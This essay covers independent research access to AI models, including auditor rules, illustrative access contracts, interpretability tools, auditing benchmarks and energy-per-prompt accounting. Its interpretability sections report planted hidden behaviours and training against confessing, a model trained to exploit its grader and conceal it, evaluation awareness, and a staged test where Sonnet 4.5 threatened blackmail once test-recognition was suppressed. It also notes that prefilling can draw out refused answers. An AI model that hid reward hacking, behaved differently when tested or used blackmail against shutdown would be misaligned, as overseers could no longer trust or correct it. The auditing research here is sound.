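*Frontier AI Auditing* sets out rules for professional auditors, and these also suit academics. Lead auditors should hold no shares in the company they audit, and payment should never depend on the findings. Audit firms should avoid relying too heavily on one client. Other industries often cap a single client's share at 10% or 15% of annual fees, though this may be too strict in a field with so few customers. Because experts are scarce, someone who recently left the company could still contribute as a specialist with a narrow task, but shouldn't lead the audit. Many of the paper's authors work for organisations that evaluate AI companies, including METR, Apollo Research and AVERI, so they have a stake in the market they describe.

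The agreement can also set the conditions for renewal before anyone knows the results, so that an academic has less reason to soften her findings to be invited back. Her paper should disclose any credits, free computing time or staff help she received from the provider, and any past job with the company.

### Two illustrative specifications

The specifications below are illustrations with invented figures. No provider has agreed to them.

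**Illustration 1: a study of explanations**

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Question | Does the assistant give tenants more favourable answers than landlords, and do activations that represent the user's role cause the difference? |
| Permissions | Send prompts with the researcher's own system prompt; read activations between layers at the last input token; edit them for one request at a time. No access to weights or gradients, and no fine-tuning |
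| Technical form | Remote execution on the provider's machines, with at most 1 gigabyte of activations leaving them |
| Version | One fixed version with its filters switched off, available for two years after publication |
| Duration | 60 business days from the first successful test, and 10 more after peer review |
| Computing budget | 500,000 answers |
| Logging | Account, time, operation and amount of data; no prompts or answers without consent |
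| Confidentiality | The provider's layer sizes and the researcher's unpublished prompts |
| Publication | 30 days for factual corrections and redactions of layer sizes; no veto |
| Disputes | A mediator named in advance decides within 10 business days |

A researcher studying energy use needs a way to check the provider's records. In the second illustration, the researcher sends ordinary requests of her own and looks for them in the logs. If the times and token counts match, she has some evidence that the logs are genuine, though she still has to check the power readings separately.

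**Illustration 2: a study of energy use**

| Term | Provision |
|---|---|
| Question | How much electricity does the service use per request, and how does this vary with input length and time of day? |
| Permissions | Receive hourly totals for electricity, busy and idle machine time, requests and tokens, with average batch sizes and a breakdown by input length. No users' prompts and no accounts on the machines |
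| Technical form | An exported file, plus one supervised visit to compare it with the original meter readings |
| Version | The ordinary service, with a dated record of changes to the model, hardware and software |
| Duration | 28 consecutive days, or 672 hourly records, and 40 business days for follow-up questions |
| Computing budget | 1,000 test requests and five days of an engineer's time |
| Logging | The provider keeps the original readings until one year after publication |
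| Confidentiality | Total traffic and exact batch sizes |
| Publication | Energy per request and a list of what it includes, whatever the result; 30 days for factual corrections |
| Disputes | An independent engineer may inspect the original readings |

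## Explaining a model with access to its internals

A researcher who can read and edit an assistant's activations still has to choose a method for interpreting them and find out whether she learns anything from it that she wouldn't have learned from more queries. Several groups tested this in 2026 on models with public weights and found smaller and less consistent benefits than one would expect from the case for white-box audits.

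### How the methods work

Gradient attribution scores each part of an input by its influence on the output. For the tenant's question, software works backwards through the network from one number, such as the score of "yes" minus the score of "no", to calculate that number's gradient for each word of the contract. A clause's score is the sum of the sizes of its words' gradients. One forward and one backward pass cover the whole contract, while leave-one-out testing needs a separate run for each clause. But gradients describe the effect of tiny changes, so they can misjudge the effect of deleting a whole clause. Relevance patching (RelP), a newer variant, changes the rules for carrying influence back through each layer to reduce these errors.

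A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations in terms of a few recognisable features. If h is the list of activations at one point in the network, the SAE approximates it as

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ.

Each d is a fixed list of numbers learned in training, each f is the strength of the corresponding feature in this activation, and b is a constant. An SAE may have tens of thousands of features, but training pushes nearly all their strengths to zero for any one input. Another language model reads the texts that activate a feature most strongly and writes a label for it, such as "rental disputes". The label may be too broad, and the SAE may have no feature for the concept the researcher cares about.

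The logit lens applies the network's last step, which scores every token, to activations from an earlier layer. This gives a list of words for a point in the middle of the computation. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces a variant, the Jacobian lens. It averages, over many texts, how a small change in an earlier activation affects the tokens the model writes from then on, so it can pick up words the model may use later in the text as well as the likely next word.

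Circuit tracing links the features behind one answer into a graph, using gradients to estimate how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, applied it to a case at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem and a software tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Claude reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. In the graph, an "ends in 91" feature, which the model had computed while reading the question, outweighed an "ends in 92" feature from the tool's result.

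Steering changes the activations while the model runs. A researcher could average the activations for tenants' prompts, subtract the average for landlords' prompts, and call the difference v. During a landlord's request, she replaces the activation h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. If the answers become more favourable, v can influence them. If α is too large, the text becomes incoherent. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) uses steering to test models' reports about themselves. It injects a known concept into the activations, asks the model about its internal state, and compares the reply with the injected concept.

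The newest methods train a language model to put activations into words. An activation oracle answers a researcher's questions about an activation, such as "Is the user a tenant?" A natural language autoencoder (NLA) needs no question. It consists of two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in less than 500 tokens.
2. The second copy sees only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.
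3. Training rewards the first copy for descriptions that lead to a close reproduction.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as 1 minus the ratio of the average squared error to the variance of the activations. Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and perfect reproduction would score 1. Their NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Descriptions can score highly and still be false. The NLAs often invented details of the text, and the rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports a more worrying result on Qwen2.5-7B. An NLA whose training started from implausible descriptions reproduced activations nearly as well as a normal one, even though 99.3% of its statements were implausible. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend relying on broad themes that recur at several tokens and confirming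 them by other means.

| Method | What it gives | Access it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | A score for each part of the input | Gradients, which the provider can compute and reduce to scores |
| Sparse autoencoder | Labelled features active at each token | Very many activations for training, then the activations for each prompt |
| Logit or Jacobian lens | Words linked to an activation | Activations and the output weights; the Jacobian lens also needs gradients once per model |
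| Circuit tracing | A graph of features that led to one answer | Activations, gradients and trained features |
| Steering | The answer after an internal change | Permission to edit activations |
| Activation oracle or NLA | A description in words | Activations; training an NLA also takes the model's weights |

An outsider without the weights can't train a natural language autoencoder (NLA) for a closed model, but the provider could train one and return only the descriptions. Using an NLA is slow. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that it generates hundreds of tokens per activation. At 300 tokens each, describing one activation for every token of a 10,000-token conversation would take 3 million tokens.

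### Planted rules in small models

To compare these methods fairly, researchers need to know the right explanation in advance. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 copies of Google's small Gemma-2-2B model, each with a planted decision rule. In one scenario, the input describes a car in ten fields, such as colour, year and horsepower, and the model answers whether to buy it. The rule depends on one to four of these fields. A third of the models also learned to give a true explanation of their rule, a third learned a false explanation that named only irrelevant fields, and a third learned no explanation.

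Each AI agent saw ten random cases with the model's answers and wrote down the rule it thought the model followed. A second AI model applied that rule to 90 other cases. Some agents also received the output of one interpretability tool for the same ten cases. Others received the text the model produced when the researchers started its answer with "yes, because" or "no, because". The table gives the share of the 90 answers that the agents' rules predicted correctly.

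| Information added to the ten answers | Models without explanations | Models with true explanations | Models with false explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's explanation | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| RelP scores | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Ordinary gradient scores | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| SAE features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

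When the explanations were true, reading them worked better than any method that used internals. When they were false or missing, the gradient methods raised accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points over the ten answers alone. The SAE, circuit tracing and the logit lens gave no reliable benefit. Each agent received only one kind of extra information, so the table doesn't show whether adding RelP to a true explanation would have improved accuracy further.

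Access to internals helped more when queries were scarce. With three cases instead of ten, RelP's lead over the answers alone grew to about 10 points, except on models that gave truthful explanations. RelP was also better at identifying the relevant fields than at finding the exact thresholds. On models that gave no explanations, agents scored 78% with RelP and 62% without it on a scale that penalises both missed and wrongly named fields. But when a rule used four fields, agents correctly predicted only 57% to 61% of those models' answers with any method, little better than guessing.

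Zhong and colleagues also found that whether a field belonged to the rule accounted for 56% of the variation in RelP scores but only 2% in logit-lens scores. Nearly half of the variation in logit-lens scores depended on which field it was. The logit-lens scores mostly reflected that the text mentioned colour, whether or not colour affected the decision.

Some of what RelP contributed was available without internals, from a better analysis of the same ten answers. One baseline was a simple program that searched for decision trees fitting those answers and let the trees vote on each new case. It scored 78.5% on the models with false explanations, almost the same as RelP. However, the program relied on the rules being decision trees, which a real auditor wouldn't know.

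### An upper limit on the benefit

*Pando* includes a mathematical bound on how much a tool can improve predictions. Let D be the record of queries and answers, V the model's explanation, W the tool's output, X a new case and Y the model's answer to it. Then, for the best possible predictor,

0 ≤ accuracy with W − accuracy without W ≤ √(½ · I(Y; W | D, V, X)).

The quantity I, the conditional mutual information, measures how much W reduces the uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows D, V and X. If the explanation already determines every answer, I is zero and no internal measurement can improve the prediction. A hidden or misleading explanation leaves more room for improvement.

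The bound is loose. A 5-point gain requires I to be at least 2 × 0.05² = 0.005 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). An answer as uncertain as a coin toss contains 0.69 nats, so a tool that supplies less than 1% of that could in principle produce a 5-point gain. The bound also describes an ideal predictor. Extra information can mislead a real predictor, and a tool that only makes known facts easier to use may still help it.

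### Searching for unknown behaviour

Pando's agents knew which decision they had to explain. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent could discover a hidden behaviour without knowing what to look for. They trained Llama 3.3 70B to show one of 14 behaviours, such as inventing citations about AI safety or quietly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They made four versions for each behaviour, or 56 models in total. Two versions learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents that described it. Within each pair, they used a weaker method to train one version not to confess and a stronger method to train the other.

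An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each set of tools. It ended each run by listing ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them was right. The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with plain chat and 58.0% with the best query-based tool.

The effect of the five tools that used internals depended on how the models had been trained. Among models with the weaker training against confessing, average success rose from 40.2% with plain chat to 46.9% for those that had learned from documents, but stayed at about 34% for those that had learned from conversations. Among models with the stronger training against confessing, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 points. Across the four groups, the gains and losses roughly cancel out.

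Steering the models towards honesty cut success to 22.3%, because steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then pursued. SAEs gave little benefit overall but helped greatly with one model, which was sceptical of AI regulation. The agent found this behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with plain chat, 8 of 16 with SAE features, and 15 of 16 with either of two query-based tools.

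Some of the failures came from the agent rather than the tools. One model cheated on programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A more capable investigator might have followed up on those features.

### Behaviour that nobody planted

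Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to detect from a model's internals. Karvonen and colleagues therefore used CHIVE, their procedure for testing explanations with edited prompts, to compare tools on behaviours that had arisen in ordinary training. Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation and a proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the edit would change the rate of a behaviour by at least 30 percentage points. It could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times.

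None of the three tools improved the predictions for Gemma-3-27B or Qwen3-8B. On 1,294 proposed edits for Gemma, the change in AUROC was between −0.012 and +0.004 in every configuration, and every 95% interval included zero. (AUROC is the chance that the predictor ranks a random edit that works above a random one that doesn't.) GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also tested as predictors, did no better with the tools than without them. Having Claude Fable 5 spend a night tuning the prompts and settings didn't help either.

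The tools' output usually mentioned both the cause and the behaviour but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the NLA's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. This may explain why similar tools do better on planted behaviours. If a model has been trained to have a secret word, that word is easy to spot because it appears in the activations but not in the prompt. When two parameter names cause an error, they are already in the prompt, so finding them in the activations gives no new information.

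### How far the results reach

These experiments don't show that access to internals is worthless. They all used open-weight models, from 2 billion parameters in Pando to 70 billion in AuditBench, with the tools available in 2025 and 2026. The other two comparisons didn't include the gradient methods that worked best in Pando. Karvonen and colleagues also excluded steering and all other interventions, because changing the model would have come close to running the experiment that the predictor was supposed to forecast.

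The way researchers build a test model matters too. *How to Train Your Model Organism* (Wang, Bau and Wallace, 2026) examined 80 of the Pando models and found that training had damaged their general abilities. The models scored 86% as high as the original Gemma on a chat test and 47% as high on a measure of how natural their reasoning looked. Wang and colleagues retrained them with a gentler method that kept the same rules. The logit lens improved most on the models whose general abilities recovered most, although this is only a correlation.

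They then trained medical models with planted biases about race, gender or age, and had an agent audit 163 of them. All three internal tools helped find the racial bias. For the age bias, steering lowered the agent's score by 0.21 on a five-point scale. Nobody knows which of these test models, if any, resembles a commercial model, so researchers can't assume a tool will succeed as often on a commercial one.

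All three comparisons also used questions that someone could answer by querying the model. Karvonen and colleagues point out that access to internals should help most where no clean query exists, for example when a researcher wants to know whether a model's unspoken suspicion of being tested changed its behaviour. In such cases, however, it is hard to tell whether the tool is right.

### Sampling controls as a cheap form of access

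AuditBench's three best tools don't need activations or gradients, but they need more control over the conversation than a chat app gives. In each tool, a helper model writes many varied prompts, the target model answers them, and the agent reads the results.

| Tool | What the service has to allow | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Text completion | The target continues raw text with no chat formatting | 58.0% |
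| User sampling | The target writes the user's next message instead of a reply | 53.2% |
| Prefilling | The researcher writes the start of the answer and the target continues it | 51.6% |

One model praised everything Anthropic researchers sent it and treated other people normally. The agent used user sampling, which meant having the model write users' messages, and the model wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different companies. With this method, the agent found the bias in 15 of 16 runs on one version and 14 of 16 on another, while none of the internal tools helped.

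The controls account for only part of the improvement. Without the helper model, the same three tools did no better than plain chat, at about 35%. The agent often used them badly or not at all. The limit on each run also covered the text the agent wrote, not the number of prompts the target answered, so agents with a helper could test many more prompts. Sheshadri and colleagues did not combine the helper with plain chat, which would have shown how much the controls contributed. The closest test gave the agent conversations from an automated auditing program, and the agent succeeded in only 30.9% of runs. That program used standard scenarios, mostly about sabotage.

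Before planning such a study of a closed model, the researcher should check which controls its API supports, because these differ between providers and can change with a new model. To test prefilling, she can send the tenant's question with an unfinished answer, such as "The landlord may not". The service may continue the sentence, begin a new answer or return an error. To test text completion, she can send half a paragraph from a news article with no instruction. If the reply is a question about what to do with the text, the service has probably added chat formatting. User sampling also requires control over the markers that show whose turn it is, and the service may insert these itself.

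A provider could offer all three to approved researchers without revealing weights or activations. This would take little extra work, because the software already turns every conversation into one continuous text before the model processes it. The main objection is safety, since prefilling can draw out answers that a model would otherwise refuse to give, which is a reason to vet users and log their sessions.

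Gradient scores would be a sensible next step. For a prompt with ten fields, the provider could return one score per field and keep the activations and gradients private. The researcher would learn which fields matter but not the exact direction to change them in, the information an attacker would want most.

### What Anthropic has found inside Claude

Companies can apply all of these methods to their own commercial models. In 2025, Anthropic researchers reported that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans ahead when it writes rhyming verse. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found the same in Claude Opus 4.6. After the model read a line ending in "grab it", the NLA's description of its activations already mentioned a rabbit. The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse and steered the model with the difference between the two versions. In about half the attempts, the next line ended in "mouse"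 or "house" instead of "rabbit".

NLAs also helped explain why early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. In one case, the descriptions showed that the model represented the user as a Russian speaker well before it answered, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

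The researchers may not have needed the internals for this. Karvonen and colleagues described the fault to two older Claude models without naming the cause, and asked for five possible causes. The right one was among the first three in 10 of 10 attempts with Opus 4.1 and 6 of 10 with Opus 4.5. For the other three published NLA cases that Karvonen and colleagues tested, the rate was at least 8 of 10. The NLA may still have helped the researchers decide which hypothesis to pursue.

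The most consequential results concern safety tests. NLA descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 recognised that it was being tested in 26% of problems from a popular programming benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations that users had agreed to share. The model's answers rarely mentioned this. The percentages depend on an arbitrary rule, which counted a conversation if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider the percentages useful for comparing tests, but not for estimating how strongly the model suspects that it is being tested.

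Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in one staged scenario where the model reads emails showing that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down. Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive, but the Jacobian lens showed the words "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When Anthropic suppressed the internal patterns linked to these and related words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. Suppressing the patterns may also have disturbed other parts of the computation, so the result doesn't show how the model would act in a real case.

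In a test with a known answer, Anthropic trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the system that graded it and to hide this. Anthropic reports that auditing agents without access to the training data discovered this motive in 12% to 15% of runs with an NLA, and in less than 3% with other tools. Access to the early training data helped more than access to the model's internals in this test. Agents that could search that data often found the cause almost at once, and an NLA gave them no further advantage.

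### What outsiders could check

Outsiders can use the API to check the behaviour that Anthropic describes, as long as the model is still available. In one experiment, a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. But outsiders can't use the API to check whether, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report, the model's activations represented the reward and editing them produced more odd numbers.

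Anthropic has released the code for both methods, along with NLAs for several open-weight models, so others can test the methods. At Anthropic's invitation, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) reviewed the work on the Jacobian lens in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. One of the reviewers, Neel Nanda, leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies the internals of language models. The version he posted online, *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, also discloses that Anthropic asked for the review.

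Nanda reproduced the core results on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model. The lens worked well with only ten short texts for setup, which makes it practical for very large models. Nanda wants to use it in audits of Google's Gemini. He expects it to suggest hypotheses, but also to miss some important concepts and produce many false positives.

This is good evidence that the lens works on more than one model, but it doesn't confirm what Anthropic read in Claude. A failed replication is just as hard to interpret. Anthropic reported that Claude can sometimes detect a concept injected into its activations, but *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* found that this did not hold for Meta's model. The paper gives Anthropic's training of Claude as the most likely reason. Someone outside Anthropic would have to repeat the experiment on Claude to tell whether that is the reason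 or the original work was mistaken.

### A procedure for testing an explanation

Suppose the researcher suspects that an assistant favours tenants because it represents the user's role at a certain layer. She can take six steps to test whether access to the model's internals improves her explanation and whether the explanation is right.

1. **Fix the measure.** Write one yes-or-no question that decides whether an answer favours the user, and keep it unchanged throughout.
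2. **Set aside test cases.** Prepare edits to contracts that neither side will use to form an explanation, run them on the model, and keep the results hidden.
3. **Set a query-only baseline with the same budget.** Give two analysts, or two copies of an AI agent, the same transcripts and the same time. One also gets the internal tools. The other gets extra queries worth as much as the tools cost, with a helper model to write them. At the earlier price of 1.75 cents per answer, $1,000 buys about 57,000 answers.
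4. **Predict the hidden results.** Both analysts state which edits will change the model's behaviour, and the researcher compares their accuracy on the same edits.
5. **Intervene on the suspected cause.** Remove the representation of the user's role from tenants' requests, and add it to landlords' requests. If it causes the difference, the first change should make the answers less favourable and the second should make them more favourable.
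6. **Run controls.** Repeat the intervention with a random change of the same size and at a different layer, and check that the answers still make sense.

The fourth step needs more test cases than one might expect. Suppose that on 200 edits, only the analyst with the tools is right on 22 and only the analyst without them is right on 12. The tools then appear to add (22 − 12)/200 = 5 points, about as much as RelP added to ten answers in Pando when the models gave no explanations. The standard error of the difference is √(34 − 10²/200)/200, or 2.9 points, so the 95% interval runs from about −1 to 11 points, which includes zero. With 800 edits and the same proportions, it would run from about 2 to 8.

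The last two steps can show that the representation matters even if the tools failed to improve the predictions. Suppose 70% of answers to tenants and 50% of answers to landlords are favourable. If removing the representation cuts the 20-point gap to 5 points and the random changes leave it at 19, the representation accounts for most of the difference on those contracts. If the gap stays near 20, the model may represent the user's role without using it for these answers, or the intervention may have removed only part of the representation. To tell which, she can train a classifier to read the role from the later layers after the intervention. If the classifier still succeeds, the intervention was incomplete, and she should repeat it at more layers before she rejects the explanation.

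## Measuring efficiency with the provider's data

In August 2025 Google became the first provider of a large commercial AI service to publish an energy measurement based on its own telemetry. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reports that the median text prompt in the Gemini apps used 0.24 Wh in May 2025. The researchers all worked at Google and used its internal readings, so outsiders can examine the method but cannot verify the data.

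### From power readings to energy per prompt

The measurement has five steps:

1. List every model that serves the Gemini apps, including the smaller ones that classify, score and route prompts.
2. Match each model to the machines assigned to it. A machine here is a host computer connected to one or more trays of accelerators, the chips that run the network.
3. For every machine and hour, read the power at the power supplies of the host and the accelerators. Record how long the machine was assigned to the model and how much of that time it sat idle.
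4. Multiply by the data centre's PUE to add cooling, power conversion and other overhead.
5. Divide by the number of prompts served in the same period, which has to be at least a day.

If P is a machine's average power in a given hour and t is the time it was assigned to the model, the sums over all machines and hours are:

total = Σ P × t × PUE

overhead = Σ P × t × (PUE − 1)

idle = Σ P(idle) × t(idle)

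active = total − overhead − idle

Google then splits the active energy between accelerators and hosts in proportion to the power each draws.

In a hypothetical example, a machine is dedicated to one model for an hour and draws 5 kilowatts on average, 3.5 for the accelerators and 1.5 for the host. It idles for 12 minutes of that hour at 2 kilowatts, and the PUE is 1.1. The total energy use is 5 × 1 × 1.1 = 5.5 kilowatt-hours. Overhead accounts for 0.5 kilowatt-hours and idling for 0.4, which leaves 3.22 for the active accelerators and 1.38 for the active host. If the machine served 20,000 prompts in that hour, each used 0.275 watt-hours on average.

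Outside estimates depend most on the model's size and the batch size. Google doesn't need either in its formulas, because the power readings and the prompt count already reflect both.

### One service, two figures

Elsworth and colleagues calculated a second figure for the same service and month, using the narrower boundary common in benchmarks. It includes only the active accelerators in the tenth of data centres with the lowest energy per prompt.

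| Wh per median prompt | Full boundary, all data centres | Narrow boundary, most efficient data centres |
|---|---|---|
| Active accelerators | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Host processors and memory | 0.06 | 0.04, not counted |
| Idle machines | 0.02 | 0.02, not counted |
| Data-centre overhead | 0.02 | 0.01, not counted |
| Published total | 0.24 | 0.10 |

Leaving out the last three components lowers the figure from 0.24 to 0.14 Wh, and counting only the most efficient data centres lowers it to 0.10 Wh.

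A researcher who has measured only the accelerators' energy use can multiply it by 0.24/0.14, or about 1.7, to approximate the full boundary. That would raise the earlier estimate of 2.85 Wh for a long Mistral request to about 4.9 Wh. But the ratio comes from Google's data centres, whose average PUE is 1.09. The multiplier would be larger for a provider with less efficient cooling or more spare machines.

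### What the median leaves out

Google's figure excludes training, data storage, users' devices and the network outside its data centres. It covers only text prompts, so it doesn't apply to generating images or video. Google didn't publish the length of the prompts, the mix of models or the spread around the median, so readers can't tell how much energy a long reasoning task uses.

Google's "median" is one model's average energy per prompt, not the energy of the middle prompt. For each day, Google calculates this average for each model and ranks the models by it. It then finds the model that served the prompt halfway along the ranking and reports that model's average.

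In an invented example, model A uses 0.1 Wh per prompt and serves 45% of prompts, model B uses 0.24 Wh and serves 40%, and model C uses 3 Wh and serves 15%. Model B serves the median prompt, so the reported figure is 0.24 Wh, but the mean is 0.59 Wh. If 6% of all prompts then move from B to A, model A serves 51% and the reported figure drops to 0.1 Wh, while the mean falls by only about 1%.

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few prompts that use very many tokens or run on little-used models distort the mean. The median is reasonable for describing a typical user's prompt, but calculating the service's total electricity use requires the mean, because multiplying the median by the number of prompts can give a total that is far too low.

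Google reports that the median Gemini prompt used 33 times less energy in May 2025 than a year earlier, which implies about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. It attributes a 23-fold reduction to better models and a 1.4-fold reduction to better use of its machines. Some of the fall could have occurred because a smaller model now handles the median prompt, but the published breakdown doesn't show how much. Because energy use changed so much in one year, the May 2025 figure is also a poor guide to Gemini's energy use in late 2026.

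### Why company figures cannot be ranked

Two other developers published figures in the summer of 2025.

| | Google | OpenAI | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | 0.24 Wh | 0.34 Wh | 1.14 grams of CO₂ equivalent and 45 millilitres of water |
| Unit | Median Gemini text prompt | "Average" ChatGPT query | A 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat |
| What it covers | Accelerators, hosts, idle machines, overhead | Not stated | Life-cycle assessment of Mistral Large 2 |
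| Method | Published | Not published | Peer-reviewed, with the French environmental agency and a consultancy |

OpenAI's figure of 0.34 Wh comes from a blog post by its chief executive, Sam Altman. If it covers only accelerators, it should be compared with Google's 0.14 Wh, and ChatGPT looks much less efficient. If it is a mean that includes long reasoning and all overhead, ChatGPT could be more efficient than Gemini, because Gemini's mean is probably well above its median. Sasha Luccioni, then climate lead at Hugging Face, told Science News in *How much energy does your AI prompt use?* that a rigorous answer would have to give a range.

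Mistral's figure of 1.14 grams is for emissions, so converting it to energy requires an emission rate. In 2024 the grids that supplied Google's data centres emitted 345 grams per kilowatt-hour, or 94 after Google subtracted the clean power it had bought. At those rates, 1.14 grams would correspond to 3.3 or 12 Wh, but neither conversion is valid for Mistral because its power comes from other grids. A life-cycle assessment can also include emissions from making the hardware, which don't depend on how much electricity the model uses.

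Google's figure of 0.26 millilitres of water per prompt covers cooling but not the water that power stations use. At Meta, that indirect use was roughly 24 times the water used at the data centres, according to a calculation by researcher Alex de Vries-Gao in Axios' *AI boom puts Big Tech's transparency to the test*. Two companies with identical servers could therefore publish very different figures, depending on whether they count indirect use.

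Even when researchers measure the same open-weight model directly, the results depend on the setup. Elsworth and colleagues compare two benchmarks of Llama 3.1 70B, one of which measured 1.7 Wh per prompt and the other 0.28 Wh, a sixfold difference. The higher figure matches the one from AI Energy Score, a benchmark that processes one request at a time.

The gap has since widened. *Energy Use of AI Inference, Efficiency Pathways, and Test-Time Scaling* (Oviedo, Kazhamiaka and colleagues, 2025) adjusts AI Energy Score's result to 1.01 Wh to allow for numerical precision and compares it with 0.04 Wh from a newer version of ML.ENERGY, a benchmark that batches requests as a commercial service would. The same model appears to use 25 times as much energy in one test as in the other. The 0.10 Wh difference between Google's and OpenAI's figures doesn't show which service is more efficient when results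 can vary this much between tests.

### The size of the possible savings

Oviedo and colleagues, who all work at Microsoft, used public data to simulate a large, busy service. Their formula for the energy of one request is

E = (PUE/3.6) × P × L/TPS,

where P is the machine's power in kilowatts, L the number of output tokens, and TPS the tokens per second that the machine produces for all its customers together. Dividing by 3.6 converts kilojoules to watt-hours. A machine with eight H100 chips that draws 7.14 kilowatts, 70% of its maximum, and produces 2,300 tokens per second uses 0.31 Wh for a 300-token answer at a PUE of 1.2.

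The study drew 10,000 random combinations of answer length, power and PUE for each model. For three open-weight models with more than 200 billion parameters, the median was 0.31 Wh per request, and half the requests fell between 0.16 and 0.60 Wh. Google's and OpenAI's figures both lie in that range, but it is too wide to strongly confirm either.

Long reasoning increased the median output from 300 to 5,000 tokens and the median energy per request about 13-fold, to 3.91 Wh. The simulation probably underestimates the energy used for the longest answers, because it keeps the machine's speed constant beyond 4,000 tokens, while real machines usually slow down.

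A small share of requests that need long reasoning can account for most of the electricity use. A billion ordinary requests per day would take 0.73 gigawatt-hours, including spare machines and networking. If one request in ten needs long reasoning, the total rises to 1.7 gigawatt-hours, and that tenth accounts for about 60% of it. A provider that published only the median electricity use per request would hide most of its total use.

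Oviedo and colleagues then estimated what improvements already in use or close to it could save, based on other groups' results.

| Area | Estimated reduction | Median ordinary request, from 0.31 Wh |
|---|---|---|
| Models, such as smaller networks trained on a larger one's answers and lower precision | 1.5 to 10 times | 0.08 Wh |
| Serving, such as reuse of stored results and routing | 1.5 to 5 times | 0.11 Wh |
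| Chips and data centres | 1.5 to 2.5 times | 0.16 Wh |

The combined estimate is a reduction of 8 to 20 times, based on multiplying moderate gains from each area, such as 2 × 2.5 × 4 = 20. Multiplying the highest values would give 125, but the techniques overlap and some interfere with each other. The estimates also assume that the answers stay good enough, which the simulation doesn't test. If requests become cheaper, people may make more of them, so total electricity use could still rise.

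### Testing savings on the real service

Each of these techniques has a possible cost to the user, which a researcher would want to measure along with the energy.

| Technique | Result cited by Oviedo and colleagues | What could get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Storing weights at 8 bits instead of 16 | 1.4 to 2.4 times as many tokens per second | Accuracy, perhaps only on hard tasks |
| Managing and compressing stored prefill results | 2 to 15 times the speed or throughput | Accuracy on long inputs, if compression loses detail |
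| Adjusting the length of reasoning | Up to 40% fewer tokens | Accuracy on problems that need many steps |
| Sending easy questions to a cheaper model | 2 to 4 times lower cost at 97% of the response quality | Answers to hard questions that look easy |

Larger batches belong on the same list, with longer waits as the possible cost, so a test has to record response times as well.

Researchers can already run such tests on open-weight models. Science News describes a German study of 14 of them, in which standard models generated 38 tokens per multiple-choice question and reasoning models generated about 540 more. One standard model, Qwen 2.5, was about as accurate as the reasoning model Cogito 70B and caused less than a third of the emissions. The study doesn't show how much a commercial provider would save by switching from a reasoning model to a standard one, because that depends on the provider's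 own models, traffic and batching.

On a commercial service, the researcher needs the provider to run the comparison. Power meters measure whole machines, so she can't alternate two settings between requests on one machine. The provider could instead split a group of machines in half, run the 16-bit model on one half and the 8-bit model on the other, and assign incoming requests to the halves at random. After a week it would swap the two versions, so that differences between the machines cancel out. Comparing the energy each version used per request would then be fair.

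She also has to account for idle time. If the 8-bit machines finish sooner and get no extra work, the energy they use while idle cancels part of the saving. The provider should therefore run the 8-bit half on fewer machines at the same response time, as it would in practice.

Measuring quality takes more data than measuring energy. Suppose the 16-bit model correctly answers 3% of test questions that the 8-bit model gets wrong, and the 8-bit model correctly answers 2% that the 16-bit model gets wrong, so switching to 8 bits lowers accuracy by one percentage point. A researcher needs about 3,900 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop at the usual 5% significance level. The average may also hide a larger drop on long contracts or in less common languages, so she should choose in advance which groups of questions to test separately.

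A useful measure for reasoning length is the extra energy used for each additional correct answer. Oviedo and colleagues' medians are 0.31 Wh for a short answer and 3.91 Wh for a long one. If short answers were right 80% of the time and long ones 90% (invented figures), long reasoning would use an extra 3.6/0.1 = 36 Wh for each additional correct answer. That much energy may be justified for a question about a rental contract but not for a shopping list. The shorter answer would always look better on energy per request alone, even if people had to ask again because the first answer was wrong.

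### The minimum a provider should publish

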